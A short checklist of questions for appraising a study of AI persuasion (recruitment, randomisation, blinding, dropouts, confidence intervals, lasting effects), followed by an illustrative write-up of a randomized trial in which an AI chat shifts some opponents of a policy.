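- Whom did the researchers approach, and how many of those people took part?
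- Did participants state their views before a lottery divided them into groups?
- What did the control group do, and does it fit the claim?
- Did the researchers fix the outcome and any cutoff before they saw the results?
- Who scored the outcome, and could they tell which group each person was in?
- How many people left each group?
- How wide is the confidence interval, and would an effect at either end of it matter?
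- If the claim is about lasting influence or real-world behaviour, did anyone measure it?

A developer that wants to report conversions could write the result like this:

> We randomly assigned 1,000 opponents of the policy to either a 15-minute chat with the AI or a neutral chat, with 500 people in each group. Afterwards, 200 people in the AI group (40 percent) supported the policy, compared with 150 in the neutral group (30 percent), a difference of 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 16). We counted everyone who left early as still opposed.
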